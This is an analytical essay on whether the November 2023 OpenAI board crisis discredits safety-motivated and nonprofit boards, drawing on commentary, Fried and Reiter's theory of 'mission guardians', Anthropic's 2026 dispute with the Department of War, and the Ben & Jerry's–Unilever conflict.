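# The 2023 OpenAI crisis as an argument against safety-motivated and nonprofit boards

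## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the five days of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive and co-founder, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees then threatened to leave, and the largest investor offered to hire them. By the following Wednesday Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were giving up their seats. The board was unusual because it belonged to a charity that controlled a business worth about $80 billion, and investors had no vote on who joined it. People have argued ever since about whether such a board is a safeguard or a hazard.

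### Shareholders' boards and nonprofit boards

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, who appoint, supervise and, if necessary, dismiss the chief executive. The directors owe the company and its owners a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. In practice this means managing the business for the shareholders' benefit. Shareholders who think the directors have done badly can vote them out, as Confino (2023) explained during the crisis in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. This arrangement is called shareholder governance.

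Startups work on the same principle but have fewer shareholders. The main ones are often venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe how these firms insist on board seats because the investment is risky. Since a handful of them often hold most of the votes, they can influence who runs the company, what it spends and whether it is sold. The well-known exception is when founders hold special shares that let them outvote everyone else, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta.

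A nonprofit corporation has no owners. Altman, Elon Musk and others set up OpenAI, Inc. in December 2015 as a nonprofit without stock, and its certificate of incorporation irrevocably dedicates its property to charitable purposes. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the certificate and the first bylaws, from January 2016. Under those bylaws, the directors are the corporation's only members, and they alone elect new directors, remove sitting ones (with or without cause) and amend the bylaws. A majority can do any of this by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. A board whose members choose their own successors is called a self-perpetuating board.

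Nonprofit directors also have fiduciary duties, but they owe them to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. The legal scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz stressed this soon after the crisis in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024). A nonprofit has no shareholders to vote its directors out, though state and federal regulators have some power to protect its assets. OpenAI's board was a mission board, meaning one whose directors must put a stated public purpose ahead of, or alongside, returns to investors.

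### The structure of 2019

OpenAI began as a research laboratory funded by donations. By its own account, it received only about $130 million of the $1 billion its backers had pledged, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and that it had found no existing legal form that would let it raise that much and keep its mission first. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

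So it built a hybrid, with the nonprofit and its board still at the top. The nonprofit owned a company called OpenAI GP LLC, which was the general partner (the partner with the power to manage) of a new for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could hold stakes in the partnership as limited partners, which gave them a share of any profits but no control. Below the partnership was another company, with the partnership as majority owner and Microsoft, later, as minority owner. OpenAI GP LLC managed that company too, so the nonprofit's board governed every entity in the structure.

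OpenAI also capped investors' returns, so it called the partnership a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A $10 million investment, for example, could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, though The Economist reported that it later changed the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025.

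Investors could hardly miss the terms. Each investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first even if it cost them some or all of their stake, and the paperwork opened with this notice in a big purple box. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz quote the lower company's operating agreement, which includes advice to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". As late as April 2023, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which covered another entity in the group, began with a warning that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one.

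Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts.

Microsoft became by far the largest backer. It put in $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, much of it as cloud computing rather than cash. In return, Fan and Nguyen report, it stood to receive up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered a certain portion of its investment. It also had licences to OpenAI's technology, but these excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. Microsoft had no board seat, though an investor of this size would normally ask for one and get it. Its president, Brad Smith, was still presenting the nonprofit as a selling point a week before the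 dismissal. At a conference in Paris on 10 November, he asked his audience whether they would have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a company under one person's complete control, a criticism of Meta.

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the 2019 arrangement with a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control, according to the company's *Our structure*.

### The six directors

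The board had nine members before 2023, according to Loeber, who pieced together its history from tax filings and archived web pages the day after the dismissal. (The 2016 bylaws permitted no more than seven, so the directors had presumably amended them by then.) Three members left in 2023: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, in January; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, in March; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, in July, to run for president. The board did not replace them, which left six directors, any four of whom made a majority.

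Three of the six directors were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the chairman of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors, meaning here that they were not employees. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora and was developing Poe, a chatbot platform that partly used OpenAI's technology and partly competed with the company. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Helen Toner worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

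None of the independent directors held equity in OpenAI. Altman held none directly, but he had a small indirect interest through a fund of Y Combinator, the startup investor he had once led. The company had created its capped stakes for employees such as Brockman and Sutskever, and the rule on directors' holdings allowed the two men to have some.

Two of the independent directors had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Its followers give to causes as different as malaria prevention and animal welfare. Some prioritize catastrophic risks from AI because they think an AI disaster could end or ruin a very long human future.

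Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of causes that effective altruists favour. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, had sat on OpenAI's board until the autumn of 2021, around the time Toner joined. Toner and McCauley served on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that got most of its money from Open Philanthropy. Fan and Nguyen describe Toner and McCauley, but not D'Angelo or the three insiders, as adherents of effective altruism.

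Accelerationists take nearly the opposite view of AI. They believe that faster technological development, including in AI, is good and that efforts to slow it do harm. Some call their position effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on "effective altruism".

### From dismissal to return

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. The public notice from OpenAI (2023) gave only one reason, which was that the board had concluded after a review that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", hindering its ability to carry out its responsibilities. The directors gave no examples, and people have disputed ever since whether safety or effective altruism had anything to do with their decision.

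Brockman was not at the meeting. The same four directors also removed him from the board but intended to keep him as an employee. He resigned that day, as did several senior researchers. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman said she was the only member of the management team who had known in advance.

Microsoft had almost no warning. Confino, citing the news site Axios, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, found out one minute before the announcement. The Economist reports that Nadella heard a few minutes before Altman did, which would be somewhat earlier. The company had no time to object on either account.

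Over the weekend investors and employees pressed the board to take Altman back, and by Saturday there were reports that the directors were discussing it. On Sunday he came to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. The talks failed, and that night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive in place of Murati, who had wanted to rehire Altman and Brockman. She returned to her previous post. Within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. Any colleagues who wanted to follow them would have jobs there.

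This offer strengthened the letter that OpenAI's staff sent to the board on Monday 20 November. The signatories told the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They demanded that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, that all the current directors then resign, and that Altman and Brockman return. For the new directors, they suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Will Hurd, who had left the board in July. If the board did not meet these demands, they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for them all.

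The number of signatures varies by source, largely because people kept signing all day. Silicon Republic reported 599 names on the published copy and a total of about 700 of 770 employees by the time it went to press. Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 out of 700. Another common figure is 745 of 770. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) gives the highest, 747 of 770 by the end of Monday. All of these totals put the share of employees who signed at nine in ten or more. Many of them had a financial as well as a professional interest in the company's future, since employees could hold stakes in the for-profit side.

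The most important signature on the letter was Sutskever's. He had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, and now wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. That left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the directors still behind the dismissal. Some of the venture capital investors were looking into legal action against the board, and others, led by Thrive Capital, were working to bring Altman back. Nadella told interviewers that he would support Altman wherever he ended up, and that OpenAI's governance would have to change.

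Late on Tuesday 21 November in California (early Wednesday on the East Coast), OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive with a new initial board of three. Taylor would chair the board, alongside Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only old director to stay. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, although Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

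The company made all this official a week later, on 29 November, in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. In messages to the staff, Altman and Taylor promised an independent review of what had happened and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board. Altman added that OpenAI had not lost any employees or customers.

Observers drew two opposed lessons from these events. Some concluded that directors who serve a mission answer to nobody and can wreck what they govern, so a company is safer when its shareholders choose the board. Others concluded that nobody can count on AI companies to restrain themselves through internal arrangements, because OpenAI had built its board to withstand commercial pressure and that pressure overturned the board's decision in five days.

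## The case made by investors and accelerationists

Investors, technology executives and accelerationists were the first to argue that the crisis discredited boards like OpenAI's. They made this argument during the crisis, when the directors had given only a one-line reason for dismissing Altman.

Vinod Khosla had made a version of this case by Monday 20 November in The Information, under the headline *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Khosla, who co-founded Sun Microsystems and runs Khosla Ventures, had money at stake as OpenAI's first venture investor. He wrote that the weekend confirmed his belief that "the wrong boards can damage companies". He added that fancy titles can give people a false sense that they understand how entrepreneurs innovate, and gave Toner's title at Georgetown as his example. He called effective altruism the directors' "religion" and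 thought its misapplication could have delayed enormous benefits from AI, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child.

Khosla wrote that the best companies follow the vision of their founders, and that the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones. This is closer to an argument for founder control, as at Meta, than for shareholder governance, since shareholders might one day want the founder gone.

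Ben Thompson made a more careful case in *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, published in Stratechery, his newsletter on the business of technology. Nadella had just announced that Altman was joining Microsoft, and Thompson assumed this would be the outcome. He thought the weekend had destroyed "the myth that anything but a for-profit corporation is the right way" to organise a company, and that the myth deserved to be destroyed. But he also wrote that the board was doing its job, since it was not charged with making money and had the power to fire Altman if it believed he was not serving the mission. He allowed that the directors might have had good cause. Thompson had long opposed AI "doomers" (people who fear that AI will end in catastrophe), and he said he was wary of a story that suited his views so well.

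Posts on social media were blunter. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) collected several from that weekend. Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted "E/acc!" on the Saturday. He also shared a thread that went back to Matt Parlmer, the founder of General Fabrication, who told "doomer people" that they had used up their one shot on a ridiculous stunt. "Beff Jezos", one of two pseudonymous accounts that had launched effective accelerationism in 2022, replied that infiltration had been the plan all along. The account advised replacing one ideology with another: "Make sure your board is e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined".

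David Sacks, a venture capitalist and ally of Elon Musk, proposed bringing Altman back, appointing a board of "founders and investors who have skin in the game", and turning the nonprofit into a C-corp, the ordinary form of American company. Under his plan, Musk would get shares for having put in the first $40 million or more.

These statements mix four arguments, and a person can accept any one of them without the others.

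### Directors with nothing to lose

People tend to take more care when they will bear part of the loss. OpenAI's independent directors held no equity, so they could risk a company worth about $80 billion without risking their own money. Sacks made this argument in his remark about skin in the game, and Mike Solana expanded on it in *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, an essay for the technology newsletter Pirate Wires. Solana argued that even the worst board of a private company usually has an economic interest in the company's success, and that OpenAI's board had none.

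Before the crisis, Thompson had a similar worry about Altman. In a passage he cut from an article on OpenAI's developer conference that month, he wrote that answering to shareholders "holds the more messianic impulses in check", and that Altman's lack of shares made him nervous. Thompson saw the irony when directors who also owned no shares removed Altman, and he continued to worry about executives who control powerful technology without a financial stake in it.

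A stake in a company gives a director a motive to protect its value. Accountability is different, because it means that somebody else can remove the director. By that standard, OpenAI's board was, in The Economist's words, "answerable only to itself". Legal scholars have since developed this point into a fuller theory.

The obvious reply is that OpenAI deliberately kept its independent directors free of equity. A director who loses money whenever the company slows down has a reason never to slow it down. Equity would have made the board more careful with investors' money, but quite possibly less careful about everyone else. Anyone who puts the mission first will see the lack of a stake as the point of the design. Thompson roughly conceded this when he wrote that the board was doing its job.

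That leaves a narrower complaint, that directors with nothing to lose carried out the dismissal badly. The facts don't fit this complaint well. Thompson described Sutskever as the leader of the move, and Sutskever was an employee whom the rules allowed to hold a stake. Solana counted D'Angelo's competing chatbot platform as a conflict of interest, which would mean the problem with D'Angelo was a conflicting stake rather than the lack of one.

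### Belief in place of judgement

Khosla's word "religion" implies that the directors were following a doctrine instead of weighing the facts. The argument is that members of a close-knit movement share assumptions that none of them test, so a board made up mostly of its members will act on those assumptions even when the evidence points elsewhere. On this view, companies should not let one movement fill their boards.

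Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, is often quoted as saying that the board "just torched $80B of value". *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) gives the full sentence, which begins "If this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", so Armstrong didn't claim to know that it was one. "Decel" is short for decelerationist, an unfriendly word for someone who wants AI to slow down.

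Solana argued that the directors sought status only from other effective altruists. "With no economic incentive in play, status dictates everything," he wrote. He thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, had the highest status in that group. His evidence that Yudkowsky had any influence over the board was thin, since it consisted of Yudkowsky's public comments on the dismissal and a denial of influence that, according to Solana, nobody had asked for.

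Journalist Garrison Lovely answered the charge that same month in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, a reply to the news site Semafor, which had written that three of the six directors had deep ties to effective altruism. Lovely agreed about Toner and McCauley, and sharply criticized OpenAI's earlier claim that no effective altruists sat on its board, but he disagreed about D'Angelo. Semafor had cited D'Angelo's work at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, the funder of Open Philanthropy, his seat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana, and his sharing some of the movement's concerns about AI. None of the long-time effective altruists Lovely asked considered D'Angelo one of them. On the movement's main online forum, Toner's name appeared 87 times, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's not at all.

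By that count, two of the four directors who voted for the dismissal were effective altruists, and they needed the other two votes to carry it. Lovely pointed out that the other two directors were senior executives at multibillion-dollar companies they had helped to found, and he doubted that two effective altruists had made them incompetent. Their experience also weakens Khosla's point about credentials, which fits Toner but not D'Angelo or Sutskever.

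Some effective altruists claimed more influence over OpenAI for their movement. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger sympathetic to the movement, joked in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* that it had "held majority control of OpenAI for one wild weekend". In a footnote, he said he wasn't sure how to count D'Angelo, who had never identified with the movement but seemed to have taken its side.

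Counting members cannot settle what moved the four directors, and Sutskever could have feared fast AI progress without belonging to anything. But the argument needs more than the presence of believers. It needs the belief to have caused the decision, and in November 2023 the people making the argument mostly took that for granted. Solana, to his credit, turned the suspicion on his own side as well. He noticed how quickly Silicon Valley had agreed on a single opinion, his own included, and how few people were asking whether Microsoft should control so powerful a technology. "Our own cult, perhaps?" he wrote. (He still thought Microsoft was probably the better owner.)

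### The comparison with Sam Bankman-Fried

Effective altruism was already in disgrace when critics accused it of fanaticism. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed a year earlier. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent champion of the movement, and in November 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud involving billions of dollars of customers' money.

Roberts compared OpenAI with FTX in Fortune on 20 November. He called it a funny coincidence that both companies had a founder called Sam, but noted that both also had a link to effective altruism. He wrote that talk of altruism had been a cover for robbery at FTX, but that OpenAI's case was more complicated and it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed to the meltdown. The Semafor article that Lovely criticised went further, citing Bankman-Fried's disregard for ordinary risk management alongside the board's performance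 and concluding that effective altruists "seem to be more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Lovely observed that the article did not mention that Bankman-Fried had provided $10 million of the $25 million Semafor raised before its launch.

The stronger form of the comparison with Bankman-Fried is that effective altruists had twice shown bad judgement about people and institutions, first by trusting him and then by mishandling Altman. The comparison is weak as guilt by association, because nobody accused OpenAI's directors of stealing anything.

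Alexander replied by citing effective altruism's whole record. He estimated that the movement had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, and was now saving around 50,000 a year. That is more than the roughly 44,000 American lives that would be saved if the United States ended gun violence, melanoma and AIDS and prevented an attack on the scale of 11 September. He weighed this against two failures, an alliance with a crypto billionaire who turned out to be a scammer and a part in a botched dismissal. He argued that any movement that does a lot will have some scandals, and that this one's ratio of achievements to scandals was at least as good as that of a political party or a large company. This argument has some force as a defence of effective altruism, but it gives much less support to putting effective altruists on boards, since skill at finding cost-effective malaria charities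 may be no help in supervising a chief executive.

Lovely replied more directly, arguing that the two cases were opposites. In April 2018, early employees of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, tried to force him out over dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. The employees, many of them effective altruists, could not remove him, so they resigned together and warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he was a trustee. He stayed on its board until 2019. Lovely described FTX as having essentially no institutional safeguards and a culture of hero worship around its founder, whereas OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss its chief executive and used it.

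FTX is also a difficult example for anyone who trusts people to run a company well when their own money is at risk. It was a for-profit company with outside investors, and Bankman-Fried had an enormous stake in it.

### People who wait for AI

Khosla's examples of AI doctors and tutors support the argument that delaying AI harms people. If AI can cure the sick and teach children who have no teacher, then every year of delay leaves some people ill or untaught whom it could have helped. Those people are as real as the victims of an AI disaster, though harder to picture. A board that slows AI down is therefore harming someone and should have to justify it.

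An effective altruist could agree with the argument so far, and the dispute is over a further premise, that the danger is too small to be worth the wait. Khosla's subtitle referred to "misplaced concern about existential risk", meaning the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Three weeks later, Robison (2023) reported in Fortune that Khosla dismissed the existential risk from sentient AI as unworthy of conversation. Shear, whom the board had made interim chief executive, put the chance of AI doom at between 5 and 50 per cent, according to Thompson, and had called for a significant slowdown. Alexander thought there was a serious risk of extinction within a few decades and could not imagine believing this without thinking it important to prepare.

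A made-up example shows how much depends on that premise. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, and waiting one year would slightly lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people alive. If the wait lowers that chance by one in a thousand, it saves eight million lives on average, far more than the million lost to the delay. If it lowers the chance by one in a hundred thousand, it saves only 80,000. The break-even point is one in 8,000, and nobody can estimate the effect of a delay anywhere near that precisely. Counting future generations would lower the break-even point further.

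Dismissing Altman also probably would not have delayed AI by much. Thompson expected much of the staff to continue their work at Microsoft, which already had a perpetual licence to OpenAI's source code and models. Khosla wrote only that the directors "could have" set AI back.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument applies to anyone who slows AI. A shareholder-elected board that delayed a medical product for a year of extra testing would leave the same patients waiting. The argument counts against mission boards in particular only if they are more likely than other boards to slow things down without good reason, which is again a question about the directors' judgement.

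### Capital and staff

Thompson's own argument was about bargaining power. Developing AI takes huge amounts of computing power, and OpenAI had ruled out an ordinary venture capital deal by being a nonprofit, so it gave Microsoft rights to its technology in exchange for credits on Microsoft's cloud service. The board kept its legal authority, but Microsoft had the money, the computers and a licence to the code. Once Microsoft also offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, the directors "had no leverage", in Thompson's words, because OpenAI was not a for-profit company with enough capital to be independent. A charity devoted to safe AI had in effect handed its work to one of the world's largest for-profit companies. Thompson concluded that self-interest aligns people with organisations better than rules do, and that a nonprofit parent makes a company "a fundamentally unstable entity to make deals with".

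The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine made the same point about OpenAI's investors, who had no governance rights: "But they have the money" (quoted in Aspan, 2023, *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*). Levine wrote that the board could keep controlling OpenAI's legal entities forever, but that there would be little point if everyone had left for Microsoft.

This is the best supported of the four arguments, because the board lost in very nearly the way this argument describes. But it goes too far as a claim about what the nonprofit form can and cannot do. Under that form, OpenAI had attracted some $13 billion from Microsoft, and by Thompson's own figures it had over $1 billion in revenue and ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* objected to blaming nonprofit governance in general, and mentioned Signal, a messaging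 app owned by a foundation. Aspan cites Felix Salmon of Axios, who pointed to the clothing company Patagonia and the drug maker Novo Nordisk as businesses whose profits fund a nonprofit. Salmon thought the trouble at OpenAI was that, unlike at those companies, the nonprofit and the business had different goals.

The for-profit arm also influenced the staff's loyalties. Lovely noted that the dismissal had derailed a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. A laboratory funded by donations would have had no such shares to sell, but Thompson's point is that it might not have been able to hire those people.

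More money would have made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. But if the people who supplied it had also received votes, the directors would have answered to them and would no longer have been free to put the mission ahead of investors. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* started from the same imbalance of power but concluded the opposite, that very rich people, including Khosla, had "defanged" a nonprofit because they disliked a personnel decision.

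Thompson thought Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, looked "increasingly tenuous as a standalone entity" and might make more sense as part of Amazon's cloud business. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares three years later at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic is a for-profit company, so the listing doesn't refute Thompson's remark about for-profit corporations, but it does count against the idea that only ordinary shareholder governance can attract this much capital.

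### The charges against Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors. This structure makes the company an obvious next target for the argument against mission-driven boards drawn from the OpenAI crisis. Critics used parts of that argument against Anthropic in 2026, though mostly in a dispute about something else.

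Anthropic wanted two exceptions to the US military's use of its Claude models, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, after months of negotiation, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. In his statement, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Department of War*, he accused Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of duplicity "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and of placing "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it had negotiated in good faith and supported every lawful national security use apart from those two.

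Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, also treated the dispute as one about beliefs. According to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*, he told CNBC that Claude had a "different policy preference" built into it, and blamed Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave. Both men were reviving the charge that ideology had replaced judgement. But Hegseth objected to contract terms and Michael objected to a model's values, and neither objection depends on who elects Anthropic's directors.

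Thompson addressed accountability more directly in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He wrote that the Department of War answers to an elected president, whereas on Anthropic's position "an unaccountable Amodei can unilaterally restrict what its models are used for". He also took up Amodei's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, arguing that if a private company developed such weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company (quoted in Gruber, 2026).

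In 2023 Thompson had wanted executives to answer to shareholders, but now he was asking why a private company should overrule elected officials. A company whose shareholders chose every director would face the same question if it insisted on the same terms. Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, called Thompson's argument the most influential version of the claim that Anthropic had been naive or foolish to resist the government. Answering a separate criticism of the company, Wiblin argued that it is not hypocritical to weigh the merits of a process against the outcome it would produce.

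Other critics objected to the trust itself around the time of the stock market listing that autumn. Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal, whose report also ran in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as an opaque body that selects four of the seven directors and can block important decisions under terms the company has not disclosed. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado whom Tangermann quotes from The Verge, said that the trust and the founders together held the real power, and that outsiders could either trust them to balance society's interests properly or not.

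## The corporate-law case against directors who answer to nobody

Commentators in 2023 rarely spent more than a sentence or two on the complaint that OpenAI's directors answered to nobody. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, develops that complaint into a full theory. They compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker. As far as they can tell, Ben & Jerry's was the first company to combine profit-seeking investors with people who could sacrifice profit for a mission and whom the investors could not remove.

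They use the term "mission guardians" for self-appointed directors or trustees who can override investors for the sake of a mission. They count only three companies that have ever had them: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Patagonia, which defenders of nonprofit ownership mentioned in 2023, doesn't qualify because it has no outside investors to override. Novo Nordisk and Hershey don't qualify because the bodies that control them depend on the companies' profits.

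### Agents without principals

When one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal), the two may want different things. Economists and lawyers call this the agency problem. Shareholders keep directors acting in their interests by voting and by paying them partly in shares, and both methods work because everyone can check a company's profit.

Nobody can check progress on "benefit humanity" in the same way. Paying OpenAI's directors by results would have required working out how much a delayed product had lowered the chance of a disaster that never happened. Humanity also cannot vote on the directors' performance. Fried and Reiter therefore describe mission guardians as "agents without principals". Nobody with a stake in the outcome can replace them for doing the job badly, and no reward encourages them to do it well. They have fiduciary duties, but at all three companies these duties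 let them put other aims ahead of profit.

Part of this theory appeared earlier in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), where the Harvard law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita criticised the idea that directors of ordinary companies will look after employees, customers and society as well as shareholders. Investors appoint those directors and often tie their pay to the share price, so the directors have good reason to favour investors when interests conflict. Anyone who accepts this and still wants a company to serve society may decide that it needs directors whom investors don't choose. Fried and Reiter's paper is about what can go wrong when a company has such directors.

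Together, the two arguments imply that directors with strong incentives will serve shareholders, while directors free of shareholders have no comparable incentive to serve anyone. Directors in the second group still have their consciences and reputations, and societies sometimes rely on those. American federal judges, for example, serve for life and earn the same salary however they rule. But judges apply written law, and a higher court can reverse them, whereas OpenAI's directors had to interpret one sentence about humanity, with no higher body to hear an appeal.

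Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, because the company will need money, business partners, its star founder and employees who own shares, and these needs will push it towards profit. Tallarita wrote soon after the OpenAI crisis that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". Fried and Reiter agree that this may happen but add that guardians may also do too much. Investors can't restrain them and they gain nothing by succeeding, so they may start a fight they can't win.

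The result can be what Fried and Reiter call double trouble, in which guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission, as they understand it. Harm to investors alone would not show that the arrangement had failed, since guardians who cost investors money while advancing the mission would be doing their job. If they also set the mission back, they are "worse than useless".

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

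Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and kept control through special shares after it went public in 1984. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever accepted a very unusual board on which it could fill two of the eleven seats, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine directors elected one another and their successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

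Unilever kept control of finances and operations. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the brand's integrity. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in any way that a majority of directors reasonably thought inconsistent with that integrity.

For about twenty years, the board and Unilever kept their quarrels private. By the board's account, it objected in 2008 to a plan to close a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever dropped the plan. If so, the board did its job by getting what it thought the mission required, though this probably cost Unilever some money.

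The open conflict was over Israel. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream there under licence since the late 1980s, including in the territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales in the territories. Fried and Reiter report that Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, grew increasingly focused on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In 2020 the company removed the territories from Zinger's licence, but he kept selling there. He had little choice, because Israeli law forbids businesses to discriminate between customers by location. In practice, the company could not leave the territories without leaving Israel altogether.

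On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had added a line saying the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that this was not its position and accused Unilever of violating the acquisition agreement.

Fried and Reiter think the directors exceeded their mission. They write that the historical mission covered only such things as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and that the company's articles required it to be nonpartisan. This reading seems too narrow, because the mission statement they quote in a footnote also includes a promise to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", and the agreement gave the board a say over licences. A director could have read those words in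 good faith and voted as the board did. Fried discloses that he once worked as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute the paper covers, but does not say which dispute or which side.

#### What the decision cost Unilever

Unilever's shares soon lost almost $10 billion of their total value of about $150 billion. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger and some shareholders sued, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. Nelson Peltz, an investor known for buying into underperforming companies and pressing for changes, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and two months later Jope announced he would retire.

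*Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026), a Fortune article based partly on an interview with Fried, gives larger figures. It reports a fall of between $20 billion and $26 billion over several months, and almost $1 billion in sales by state funds.

The lawsuits and the states' sales clearly followed from the board's decision, but $1 billion is less than 1% of what Unilever was worth. The fall in the share price is harder to attribute to the board, because Unilever published disappointing results in the same week. The news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall blamed rising commodity prices in its headline. Their source for Jope's departure attributes it to Peltz's arrival and a "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed bid for the consumer health business of the drug maker GSK. Fried and Reiter mention the poor results but don't try to separate their effect from that of the board's decision. The board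 certainly harmed Unilever, but nobody has shown that it cost the company anything like $10 billion.

#### What happened to the mission

In June 2022, Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks. His license had been about to expire, and now he could sell the ice cream there for as long as he liked. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors either misjudged the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

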